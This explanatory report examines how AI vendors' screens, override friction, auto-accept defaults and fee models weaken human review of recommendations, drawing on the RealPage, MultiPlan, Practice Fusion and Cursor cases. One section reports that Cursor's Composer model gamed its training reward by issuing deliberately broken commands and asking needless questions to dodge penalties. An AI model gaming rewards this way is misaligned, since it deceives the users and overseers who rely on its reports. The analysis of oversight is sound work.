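# How vendors' design choices weaken human review of AI recommendations

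## What a human sign-off is for and when a reviewer stops checking

Many AI systems propose a rent, a diagnosis, a fraud finding or a code change, and nothing happens until a person approves it. This is usually called having a "human in the loop", and lawmakers rely heavily on it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and manuals that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. The company that sells the recommendations often also designs the approval screen, and it may earn more when people approve. So a buyer, an auditor or a court that finds a person's name under a decision still has to work out whether that person reviewed it.

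Suppose a property manager runs a building of 300 flats, and pricing software (RealPage is a well-known seller) recommends a rent for each flat that is about to fall vacant. She can accept the whole list with one click, or change a figure and give a reason. The vendor, the company that builds and sells the system, wrote the formula behind the rents. It also chose what the screen shows, how many steps a change takes and what happens if she does nothing (the default). The deployer, here the management firm that employs her, bought the software, set its options, and decides how much time she gets and how to judge her work. She is the reviewer, and she accepts or rejects the recommendations on terms that the vendor and her employer have set. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, argues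 that all three should share the work of oversight, but that nearly all of it now falls on the user.

### What an approval can add

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons a lawmaker might want a person involved in an automated decision, including protecting jobs and slowing the process down. When a recommendation needs approval, the most important purposes are catching errors, adding knowledge the system lacks, and placing responsibility. The paper counts the first two together as one "corrective" reason and the third as a separate reason.

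The obvious purpose of a human sign-off is to catch errors, as when a manager notices that the software has taken a studio for a two-bedroom flat. Crootof and colleagues describe what happened without one at Michigan's unemployment agency, which let a system called MIDAS accuse claimants of fraud and seize their wages and tax refunds with no person involved. A later audit found that 93% of the system's findings were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% were wrong. The two sets of cases weren't selected to be comparable, so the gap is only a rough guide to what the reviewers achieved. They probably stopped many false accusations, but close to half of those they let through were false.

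Adding knowledge is different because the recommendation may be correct given the system's data. The manager knows that scaffolding will cover the windows until June. In Crootof and colleagues' medical example, a program rates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, but the doctor knows that this patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse one.

Placing responsibility requires much less of the reviewer, only a name and a click. A sign-off by someone without the time, information or authority to refuse can serve this purpose but not the other two. M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang call such a person a "liability sponge". Elish also uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame and so protects the system and its builders. *Humans in the Loop* recounts the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The display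 that showed which station was steering used type so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but nobody who developed or deployed the navigation system has faced any known consequence.

### Automation bias

When a competent manager approves a plainly wrong rent, the standard explanation is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. Green describes its two forms using the established terms. In a commission error, the person acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when the manager accepts $2,900 for a flat although she let an identical one last week for $2,300. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the system raised no alert. For example, a flat may stay underpriced for months because the software never lists it and the manager never looks. Omission errors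 are hard to audit because an approval log contains only what the system proposed, so there is no approval to inspect.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from over 100 experts, concludes that automation bias "persists with new AI tools". The older evidence comes from aviation and monitoring tasks, and the newer evidence from AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The report adds that the bias's size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. This matters here because the vendor designs the interface and the deployer largely sets the accountability.

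*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports experimental results for 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy well above the unaided level on the 46 questions the model got right. It brought no meaningful gain on the 76 the model got wrong, where people adopted a wrong AI answer more often than not.

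According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act mentions. Awareness may not help much, though, if the reviewer has sound reasons for not checking.

### When checking pays

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that accepting wrong advice is partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking the advice against the benefit of doing so.

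If the manager accepts a rent unseen, her expected loss is p × L, where p is the chance of error as she believes it to be and L is the loss that she herself bears when an error gets through. If she checks, she pays the cost of checking, k, every time. With probability p × d the check reveals an error, and she pays r, the cost of an override. With probability p × (1 − d) there is an error, she misses it, and she bears L anyway. Checking is the cheaper course when k + p × d × r + p × (1 − d) × L is less than p × L, which simplifies to:

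**p × d × (L − r) > k**

Suppose she believes that 3 in 100 recommendations are wrong, a check reveals 80% of errors, a bad rent costs her $500 and a check costs $6 of her time. If changing a rent costs $20 in effort (r = $20), the left side is 0.03 × 0.8 × $480 = $11.52, which is more than $6, so she checks. If a change also requires a written justification and an uncomfortable call with her supervisor, raising r to $300, the left side falls to 0.03 × 0.8 × $200 = $4.80. She stops checking once r exceeds $250.

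In the second case, the rents are no better and the manager is just as able. She would still refuse a wrong rent if she happened to see one, because $300 is less than $500. She has stopped looking for wrong rents, but if an auditor asks whether she feels free to override a bad recommendation, she will honestly say yes.

| Term | Example | What the vendor's design can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| p, believed chance of error | 3% | Lower it with accuracy claims, confidence scores or a polished presentation |
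| d, chance that a check reveals an error | 80% | Raise or lower it by showing or hiding the data behind the recommendation |
| L, loss the reviewer bears | $500 | Little through the screen; contracts, employers and liability law set most of it |
| r, cost of an override | $20 or $300 | Raise it with extra steps, compulsory reasons or escalation to a superior |
| k, cost of checking | $6 | Raise it by scattering the evidence over several screens |

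Vasconcelos and colleagues found support for several of these effects in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's mistakes easy to spot. In a group of only 15 people who saw the AI's route change colour where it went through a wall, which changes k and d, overreliance fell to zero. Raising the bonus for a correct maze from $0.01 to $0.50, which in effect raises L, also made people less likely to follow wrong advice.

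*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of r among these studies. In it, 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions, labelled as AI output, against tables from company reports. Half had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. This extra work led them to reject fewer figures, as the model predicts. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66% in the raw comparison, and no difference after controlling for other factors).

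In the same study, d varied widely with the kind of error. People caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. The value of d can also change over time. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it.

The believed error rate p is harder to get right than it looks, and *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works out what happens when it is wrong. In this finer model, the reviewer chooses how many minutes to spend checking, and checking is no longer worth the time when the error rate falls below κ / (c − R). Here κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there, c is the later loss from a missed error and R is the time needed to repair one, all in minutes. With values of 5, 600 and 10, the threshold is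 0.85%. When the system's error rate is above that, a reviewer with accurate beliefs lets errors through at exactly 0.85%, because she checks less when the system is better. Raising R to 300 minutes roughly doubles both the threshold and the rate of missed errors, to 1.67%. Override friction, which raises R, therefore lets more errors through in this model even when reviewers keep checking.

Lijo tested the effect of false confidence with an AI model as the reviewer, so the result isn't direct evidence about people. When the reviewer was given an error rate that was a tenth of the true one, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

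A reviewer also has less reason to check when she knows that p is low. At an error rate of 3%, the manager needs more than $270 at stake before a check is worth $6 to her (with r at $20). At 0.3%, she needs more than $2,520. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of this in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. They show that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as AI errors become rare. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon had already described a narrower form of the problem. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* says one consequence is that a firm may rationally prefer a less reliable system because it keeps the staff attentive.

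A court or legislature can change L directly. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models how the law might divide liability for harm between an AI's manufacturer and the person who uses its predictions.

The model is an illustration that leaves out habit, tiredness and temperament. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, a bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, although it may have been too small or too hard to win. Participants who started with three wrong AI figures in a row were no more vigilant afterwards, whereas someone updating p would have been. Their general attitude to AI predicted performance best, and sceptics caught more errors. The inequality helps show whether a design change encourages or discourages checking, but it can't predict what a particular manager will do on a particular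 occasion.

### When accepting is the right answer

People may also accept recommendations because the recommendations are right. Good evidence supports this explanation, and anyone who claims that a vendor's design has weakened review needs to address it.

Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, discusses an experiment in which recruiters judged candidates with AI help. The recruiters would have been right 85% of the time had they accepted every AI recommendation, and Collins would take them off the task altogether. More generally, Collins writes, a person with a good algorithm does better than the person alone but worse than the algorithm alone. Green, a critic of these systems, reports that judges in several parts of the United States often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, typically for the worse, and that they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white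 defendants with the same risk score. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out the irony that the people whose imperfections the system was meant to overcome become its overseers. The same paper notes cases in which operators did catch a system's errors, and calls the research as a whole mixed.

The inequality can also include the cost of wrongly refusing a good rent, which it has so far assumed never happens. Suppose checking leads the manager to refuse one good recommendation in twenty, and each such mistake costs her $220 ($20 in effort and $200 from a worse rent). Those mistakes cost 0.97 × 0.05 × $220 = $10.67 per recommendation. The benefit of checking drops from $11.52 to $0.85, and she would do better to accept everything.

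But the rival explanation cannot account for people accepting wrong answers when they would have done better alone. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a systematic finding. The explanation also doesn't cover the manager who faces a $300 override. If the work of setting another rent accounts for only $20 of that, the other $280 comes from how someone designed the process, and checking is worth $11.52 to the business as a whole but $4.80 to her.

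Rubber-stamping means approving a recommendation without an examination that could have led to a refusal. Most rubber-stamped recommendations from a good system are still fine. Acceptance is justified if the reviewer examined the recommendation and found no reason to refuse it. It can also be justified without an examination if the deployer has evidence that errors are too rare or too minor to be worth looking for, counting the losses to tenants and other outsiders. In that case, it would be more candid to say that the software decides. Gathering the evidence also takes work. In Lijo's example, the deployer would have to audit 352 drafts without finding a single error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%.

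The acceptance rate, meaning the share of recommendations that people adopt, is a poor way to tell whether a reviewer is checking. At a 3% error rate, 30 of 1,000 recommended rents are wrong. A manager who checks them all, catches 80% of the errors and refuses nothing else stops 24 wrong rents and accepts the other 976. A manager who never looks accepts all 1,000, including the 30 wrong ones. Their acceptance rates differ by only 2.4 percentage points, and a few changes made on a whim would hide that difference.

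## Find out what the vendor gains when its recommendations are accepted

An auditor can't tell from an acceptance rate whether anyone checked the recommendations, and so needs other evidence. An easy first step is to find out whether the vendor earns more, either now or when the contract comes up for renewal, if the manager accepts a recommended rent of $2,900 instead of setting $2,300.

The contract usually gives the fee formula, but it may leave out much of what the vendor gains. The auditor should also ask for the sales presentation, the invoices (including any credits for refused recommendations), the bonus rules for the vendor's staff, and the names of anyone else who pays the vendor.

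| How the vendor benefits | What an acceptance is worth to it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Share of savings or extra revenue | A cut of each accepted recommendation | Fee clause, credits on invoices |
| Flat licence | Nothing at once, but better figures at renewal | Renewal presentation and its definition of "results" |
| Payment by a third party | Whatever the third party will pay for changed decisions | The vendor's other contracts, a suspiciously low price |
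| Charge per use | Little directly, though more use means more income | Price list, bills |
| Training on users' responses | Data that shapes the next version | Data terms, the vendor's technical posts |

### A share of the savings

MultiPlan, now called Claritev, recommends how much American health plans should pay for medical bills. Many employers pay for their workers' care themselves and hire an insurer to run the plan. When a worker sees a doctor outside the plan's network, the insurer often consults MultiPlan, which typically recommends paying less than the doctor billed. According to The New York Times' *Insurers reap hidden fees by slashing payments. You may get the bill* (2024), MultiPlan and the insurer often each charge the employer a percentage of the difference between the bill and the payment.

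Most of Claritev's revenue depends on clients accepting its recommended cuts. According to its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), percentage-of-savings fees brought in 84.0% of its $965 million revenue, and flat monthly fees per member brought in 9.3%. The company identified $25.0 billion in potential savings that year, so its percentage fees averaged at least 3.2 cents per dollar saved. (The true average is higher, because the $25.0 billion includes cuts that clients declined and savings under flat fees.) At that rate, if MultiPlan recommends paying $4,000 on a $10,000 bill, it earns about $190 when the client accepts the cut and nothing when the client pays in full. According to the filing, clients make the final decision and may reject all or part of a cut.

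But the client is usually an insurer, which also earns more when the payment is reduced further. Two executives of UnitedHealthcare, the largest insurer, testified that it has made about $1 billion a year from its out-of-network savings programs. The New York Times also found court records on eight addiction-treatment centres in California. The centres received $2.56 million for treating patients, while Cigna collected $4.47 million from employers for processing the claims and MultiPlan took $1.22 million. Former MultiPlan employees said their bonuses depended on the reductions.

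The people who could refuse a recommendation work for a company that gains when they accept it, and a patient may bear much of the loss. UnitedHealthcare paid one surgeon $5,449.27 for an operation on Gail Lawson, leaving her with a bill of more than $100,000. Doctors can try to negotiate, but some offers came with deadlines only hours away and the threat of a lower payment if the doctors refused.

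MultiPlan and the insurers defend the cuts as a way to fight rampant overbilling. Cigna said its fee doesn't affect what doctors receive, and that it collects nothing if the patient has to pay the balance. Claritev argues that because its fee usually depends on the savings it finds, its revenue model is "aligned with the interests of our clients". This is partly true, because an employer saves money when a bill shrinks, but it leaves out the patient. In a letter to the company, US senators Wyden and Sanders (2024) called the fee a conflict of interest between pricing a claim and the plan's duty to provide the benefits it promised. *New lawsuit accuses MultiPlan, insurers of out-of-network pricing "cartel"* (Romero, 2026) reports on an antitrust complaint against MultiPlan and about two dozen insurers and plan administrators, whose allegations remain unproven.

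### Renewals and charges for use

With a flat licence, the vendor earns the same whether the manager accepts a recommended rent or changes it. At renewal, though, the vendor has to convince the buyer that the software was worth the money, and a rent that nobody adopted can't have raised revenue. The vendor's account manager therefore has a reason to press for acceptance. The buyer should check how the vendor calculates its results, because a report that covers only accepted recommendations will make the software look better than it is if the manager has already rejected the worst ones.

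A vendor that charges for use, by contrast, can gain when a user rejects its output. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* gives the price of Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model used for coding, as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). At those prices, a task with 200,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens would cost $1.25. If the user rejects the result and asks for another attempt, the model's seller earns roughly another $1.25. A request for approval that halts a long task also halts the charges, so the seller may gain from asking less often, whatever the answer. Retries instead cost money for a company that buys tokens from the seller and charges its own users a flat subscription.

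### Practice Fusion: an opioid maker pays for the alert

Practice Fusion gave doctors its electronic health records software for free. Part of its income came from drug companies, which paid it to create alerts that suggested tests or other steps while a doctor was seeing a patient. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true in a deal to defer its prosecution, describes one such alert. An opioid maker, which the document calls Pharma Co. X, paid for it.

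Practice Fusion and the drug maker began talking in autumn 2013. They discussed using the software to screen patients for their suitability for long-term opioid treatment, including any history of substance abuse, but didn't pursue an alert for that purpose. By March 2015 the drug maker was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses, and Practice Fusion was promoting its software's potential to "influence provider behavior". Practice Fusion's staff calculated that a pain alert would earn the drug maker 5.8 to 7.8 times what it cost. The revised estimate in April 2015 was 2,777 additional patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue.

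An auditor would have had trouble finding any of this in the formal documents. The employee who had modelled the return on investment wrote, "Don't include the ROI in the proposal," and added that staff would explain it to the client themselves. That employee later received the only commission on the deal. Another manager wanted to "sell it as a study". The contract took effect in March 2016, and the doctors who would see the alert weren't a party to it. It named the drug maker as the source of funds and listed $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past data. But it also stated that the project would follow national guidelines and wouldn't encourage use of the drug maker's own products.

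The drug maker's marketing staff helped with the design. One of them proposed a box that doctors could tick to record that they had started a patient on an extended-release opioid, and hoped it would prompt them to reconsider the patient's treatment. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain or prescribing extended-release opioids, approved a draft that listed them as a treatment option.

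The finished alert had three parts. The first encouraged the doctor to record a pain score. The second suggested a longer pain questionnaire for patients who had scored at least four out of ten more than once in three months, or who had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third called for a follow-up plan and listed nine options. Opioid therapy, with the extended-release kind in brackets, was presented as equal to physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers and referral to a specialist. Staff at both companies had read the federal guidelines, which recommended non-opioid treatment over opioids, and immediate-release opioids first for patients who did start on them.

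The alert fired about 230 million times between July 2016 and spring 2019. A doctor still had to decide on each prescription, and the menu offered many other choices. If the alert changed prescribing, it did so by drawing attention to pain and making a drug meant for severe cases look like an ordinary option.

The evidence that the alert worked is weaker than the evidence of what the companies wanted. Doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't, but doctors with more patients in pain would probably have received the alerts and prescribed more of these drugs even if the alerts had no effect. In a December 2016 presentation, Practice Fusion told the drug maker that prescriptions had shifted from immediate-release to extended-release opioids since the launch, which doesn't show what would have happened without the alert. Practice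 Fusion also reported that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain afterwards, the worst result among the five kinds of drug it compared. A lawyer for the drug maker considered pausing the program, but it continued for more than two years.

In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, including more than $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The civil settlements also covered alleged kickbacks in 13 other arrangements with drug companies, as well as false statements about what the software could do, according to the law firm Bricker Graydon's *EHR vendor Practice Fusion agrees to $145 million settlement*. The total therefore doesn't measure the harm from this one alert. Practice Fusion also removed every alert that a drug company had paid for, according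 to its agreement with the Department of Justice.

A medical practice that checked only its own bill would have found that the product was free and that the vendor charged nothing for accepting a recommendation. When a product is free or unusually cheap, the buyer should ask who else pays for it and what they get in return.

### When users' acceptances train the model

A vendor can benefit from an acceptance even if nobody pays for it, because the vendor can use it to train the next version. Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how Cursor learns from these responses, using a system that handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns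 a higher average score, or reward.

In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

**0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25**

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real formula also accounts for the suggestion's length and some other factors. Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions than before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all the improvement came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. Programmers will welcome that, but a buyer who heard only about the 28% might expect much better code.

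The formula contains no term for whether a suggestion is correct. Suppose a vendor trained rent software this way. One type of recommendation is right 90% of the time but looks odd, so managers accept 40% of the time. Another is right 70% of the time but looks familiar, so managers accept 60% of the time. The expected rewards are 0.15 and 0.35, so training favours the less accurate type. If managers checked well, they would accept more of the first type and fewer of the second, which would reduce the problem. Reviewers who have stopped checking reward wrong recommendations as much as right ones. Bad suggestions are easier to catch in code, because a programmer often finds out quickly that it doesn't run, whereas a property manager never learns what a different rent would have brought in.

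In 2024, Wen and colleagues showed that training a model on human approval could make it better at convincing people who had little time that its answers were right, without making it better at the task. Their experiment used evaluators, but vendors now train on the reactions of customers at work.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor does this with Composer, a model for longer coding tasks. Cursor could release a retrained version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

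Training also produced behaviour that earned reward without helping anyone. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model began to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed and changed the reward in both cases. It argues that such behaviour is more likely to be caught with real users than in a simulated test, because people who want to finish their work will object. This is plausible for a broken command or a needless question, but much less reassuring for a subtle error that the user accepts and never discovers, because such an error produces neither a complaint nor a deleted edit.

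GitHub found a milder problem with its coding assistant, Copilot. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, it originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It added other measures, including how much accepted text the programmer keeps, and it also runs suggested code against tests. A buyer should ask for the test results, because code that a programmer was happy to keep can still fail a test.

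### Why a motive isn't proof

GitHub's change of course is also evidence against a purely cynical view of vendors. Customers complained, and the company had a commercial reason to listen. Suppose a vendor earns $2 for each rent recommendation accepted and would lose $50,000 if the property firm left. Pushing a bad recommendation pays only if the chance that it drives the firm away is below 1 in 25,000. When fees are small and errors are visible, the fear of losing a customer can easily outweigh the gain from an acceptance. That fear restrains the vendor much less when the customer can't see the error or when the error harms someone else. Doctors paid nothing for Practice Fusion's software, and any harm from an unsuitable opioid fell on their patients.

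A flat licence fee further weakens the vendor's motive to encourage acceptance, but the vendor can still build a bad approval screen through carelessness. A screen that makes acceptance quick may simply save time on recommendations that are nearly always right. A fee based on savings doesn't show that anyone changed a screen or a formula to collect more. Practice Fusion is an unusually clear case because its emails connect the payment to particular design choices, and most auditors won't have such emails.

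Claritev sells some of its services under both percentage and flat fees. A regulator with access to its data could compare the cuts it recommends for similar bills, and how often clients accept them, under each fee type. Clients choose their fee type, so a difference could reflect the kinds of client involved. A change in recommendations or screens soon after a client switched fee types would be stronger evidence.

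## A documented case: software that recommends rents and hotel prices

Litigation sometimes reveals documents that a buyer would never see. The fullest public account of how a vendor can steer the people who review its recommendations comes from the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), an antitrust case in which the federal government and ten states sued RealPage and several large landlords. The plaintiffs alleged that competing landlords shared private data through RealPage's software and used it to align their rents. To support that claim, their amended complaint of January 2025 described how a property manager approves or refuses a recommended rent.

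That description comes from the government. RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing, on terms that restrict its use of competitors' data and some software features, so the claims against it never went to trial. Bisnow's *Landlords Baffled By DOJ's Collusion Allegations In RealPage Suit* reports RealPage's position that the software is simply a tool, and that landlords may override its recommendations and frequently do. Greystar, one of the landlords in the case, said on its website that it was disappointed to be added to the lawsuit and that it conducts its business with "the utmost integrity", according to the trade publication Multifamily Dive.

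### One morning at the approval screen

RealPage's two main programs at the time were YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM). According to the complaint, they ran overnight. For each floor plan (a group of similar flats, such as all the one-bedrooms), the software forecast vacancies and applications, drew on private lease data from competing buildings, and recommended a rent. The manager received the recommendations in the morning and had until 9:30 to respond to them.

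For each floor plan, she could accept the recommendation, keep yesterday's rent or enter a different one. The government alleges that she could accept several or all of the recommendations at once, but had to refuse them one at a time. She had to write "specific business commentary" for every refusal, even if she only wanted to keep yesterday's rent.

RealPage allegedly also limited the reasons a manager could give for rejecting a recommendation. Preferring another price wasn't enough, and the manager had to point to something the model couldn't account for, such as building work nearby or a renovation. This rule lets managers add knowledge the system lacks, which is one of the main purposes of human review, but gives them very little room to catch the system's errors. In the case of the flat recommended at $2,900 one week after an identical one went for $2,300, the earlier lease is already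 in the software's data, so the rule, read strictly, gives the manager no acceptable reason to refuse.

Her refusal and reason then went to a pricing advisor at RealPage. Within an hour of her review, the advisor accepted the prices they agreed on and took any dispute to the landlord's regional manager, usually the property manager's boss. The complaint specifically mentions disagreements about direction, such as when the property manager wanted to lower a rent that the software recommended raising. A RealPage manager told a client's staff in a training session that the advisor would then "stop the process" and talk to the property manager's supervisors.

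According to the complaint, a landlord asked RealPage in 2023 why AIRM was recommending higher rents at a building with too many vacancies while similar buildings were cutting theirs. A senior executive replied that the model would recommend the highest rent it could without affecting demand. The government also alleges that neither program would ever recommend a rent below the bottom of the market range it had calculated. If a building needed a lower rent to fill its flats, a person had to override the software, and would probably disagree with the advisor about whether the rent should go up or down.

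A landlord might have good reasons to want this process. Leasing staff who dislike empty flats or haggling may cut rents too readily. The client in the training session valued the escalation because it would stop property managers from acting on emotion. The vendor can also learn from written reasons what its model is missing. RealPage called its advisors part of a system of "checks and balances".

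But a refusal could involve both the RealPage advisor and the manager's boss, whereas an acceptance went no further than the advisor. A landlord that wanted a second opinion on its managers' judgement could have had someone with no stake in the software question refusals and a sample of acceptances. The complaint says that in at least 683 zip codes a single RealPage advisor was responsible for properties run by different landlords, some of which might compete with one another. Landlords could use their own revenue managers instead, but RealPage required those employees to take a multiday certification course and pass a written exam.

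The deadline makes this worse for a manager with a long list. Suppose she has twelve floor plans to review and half an hour left. If writing an acceptable reason takes five minutes, six refusals would leave no time to check anything. Accepting all twelve recommendations takes seconds. One client complained to RealPage about the design, saying it was "almost like we made it hard to do anything but" take the recommendations.

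Even a manager who rejected every recommendation would not have set rents on her own. After she entered a price for a floor plan, the software calculated each flat's rent for every start date and lease length. It adjusted for factors such as the view, how long the flat had been empty and how many other leases would end at the same time. For landlords who used a setting that RealPage strongly recommended, the adjustment for lease endings also took competitors' future vacancies into account and could only raise the rent. An auditor who sees the manager's name beside a floor plan price should therefore ask whether she also approved the rent quoted to the tenant.

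### Auto-accept

Both programs had an auto-accept function, so the manager didn't have to look at every recommendation. By default, it adopted any change of up to 3% in a day and 8% in a week, though the landlord could set other limits. On a $2,000 rent, those defaults allow a change of $60 in a day and $160 in a week. If the software recommended the largest permitted increase four weeks in a row, the rent would reach $2,721 without anyone approving it. That is the maximum, not a forecast, but it shows how little a weekly limit restrains a price that can rise again the next week.

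Landlords could also turn on partial auto-accept, which applied as much of a recommended change as the limits allowed when the full change exceeded them. Suppose the software recommends raising the rent from $2,000 to $2,100, a 5% increase, and the daily limit is 3%. The rent rises to $2,060. If the software still recommends $2,100 the next day, the remaining $40 is an increase of less than 2%, so it is also accepted automatically. The limit only spreads the 5% increase over two days, though a landlord might expect it to ensure that a person reviews any increase above 3%.

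Landlords could change the limits or switch the function off, but the government alleges that RealPage worked hard to stop them. RealPage told staff in internal guidance to confirm that auto-accept was on when a new client started. Its training material set out a plan to build clients' trust until they would let the function run with very wide limits, which the material described as "accept all recommendations". Advisors learned to have an "accountability conversation" with clients who were reluctant to widen the limits.

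RealPage allegedly trained its advisors to suggest that landlords who didn't want auto-accept turn it on with limits of 0%, a setting at which it would never accept a price change. Once it was on, the advisor only had to persuade the landlord to raise the limits. Going from 0% to 1% looks like a small adjustment, but it allows the software to start changing rents without anyone's approval.

Auto-accept can be reasonable when nearly all small changes are harmless, because asking a manager to approve each one wastes her time and may make her less attentive to the large ones. A landlord could test the software for a few months, measure how often small changes were mistakes, and set the limits accordingly. The guidance quoted in the complaint instead makes wide limits the goal from the start and ties them to the client's trust, which can grow simply because nobody has noticed a mistake.

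### The agreed measure of success

According to the complaint, clients who used RealPage's advisory service also agreed to judge the software by revenue growth rather than occupancy, to align leasing agents' commissions with that goal, and to quote prospective tenants only rents from the software.

The choice of measure can decide whether an override looks like good work. The building of 300 flats brings in $570,000 a month at a rent of $2,000 with 95% of the flats let, and $579,600 at $2,100 with 92% let. The higher rent raises revenue by 1.7% and leaves nine more flats empty. A manager who refuses the increase has done well if her employer judges her on occupancy, but badly if it judges her on revenue.

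Landlords reasonably care about revenue, and it partly reflects vacancies because an empty flat earns nothing, but it is an easy test for the software to pass. Rents rise in a strong market whatever program a landlord uses, so revenue can grow even if every recommendation was worse than what the manager would have chosen. A fair test would compare the building with similar ones that don't use the software.

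### What the acceptance figures measure

RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted when the final floor plan price is within 1% of it. By that measure, landlords across the country accepted between 40% and 50% of recommendations for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023. If the design worked as the government suggests, one might expect managers to have accepted nearly all of them. The government argued that the measure understated the software's influence, and gave figures for bands wider than 1%.

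| Final price is within | On a recommended rent of $2,000 | Share of final prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,980 to $2,020 | 40–50% |
| 2.5% | $1,950 to $2,050 | Nearly 60% |
| 5% | $1,900 to $2,100 | More than 85% |

So one side could say that managers refused at least half of the recommendations, and the other that the final rent was close to the recommended one in more than 85% of cases. Both descriptions fit the same prices, but they differ on whether setting a rent $90 a month away from the recommended one, or $1,080 over a year's lease, counts as independent judgement.

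The 5% band has a serious weakness as evidence of influence, because the software produced new recommendations every day and rents don't usually move far in a day. Suppose yesterday's rent was $2,000 and this morning's recommendation is $2,060. Here are five things the manager might do.

| Manager's decision | Final rent | Distance from recommendation | Accepted by RealPage's definition? | Within 5%? | Share of recommended change adopted |
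|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | $2,060 | 0% | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Goes halfway | $2,030 | 1.5% | No | Yes | 50% |
| Keeps yesterday's rent | $2,000 | 2.9% | No | Yes | 0% |
| Lowers the rent | $1,970 | 4.4% | No | Yes | −50% |
| Raises it further | $2,120 | 2.9% | No | Yes | 200% |

All five decisions fall within 5%, including the one where she cut the rent after the software had recommended an increase. A manager who never opened the program and never changed a rent would also be within 5% whenever the recommended increase was no more than about $105. Being within 5% therefore doesn't by itself show that the recommendation influenced her.

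The same problem affects RealPage's figure, though less severely. If the recommendation is $2,015 and the manager keeps the rent at $2,000, the final price is only 0.7% away, and RealPage counts her refusal as an acceptance. Some of the acceptances in the 40–50% figure may come from managers who left the rent unchanged.

Other errors make RealPage's figure too low. In the example of partial auto-accept, the software recommended $2,100 and the daily limit held the rent at $2,060. Because that is 1.9% below the recommendation, it counts as not accepted, although no person refused it. A manager who moves the rent halfway to the recommended price has also responded to the recommendation, but her decision counts as a refusal. One RealPage employee acknowledged that the gap between the recommended and final prices was a more useful measure than whether the recommendation was accepted.

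The last column of the table is a better measure than either side's. It divides the change the manager made by the change the software recommended:

**share adopted = (final rent − yesterday's rent) ÷ (recommended rent − yesterday's rent)**

Psychologists who study how people use advice use a similar ratio called the weight of advice. It distinguishes the manager who followed the software from the one who left the rent unchanged. It is undefined when the software recommends no change, because the denominator is zero, and erratic when the recommended change is tiny. It also doesn't show whether the manager would have raised the rent anyway, which would require her to write down her own figure before seeing the recommendation.

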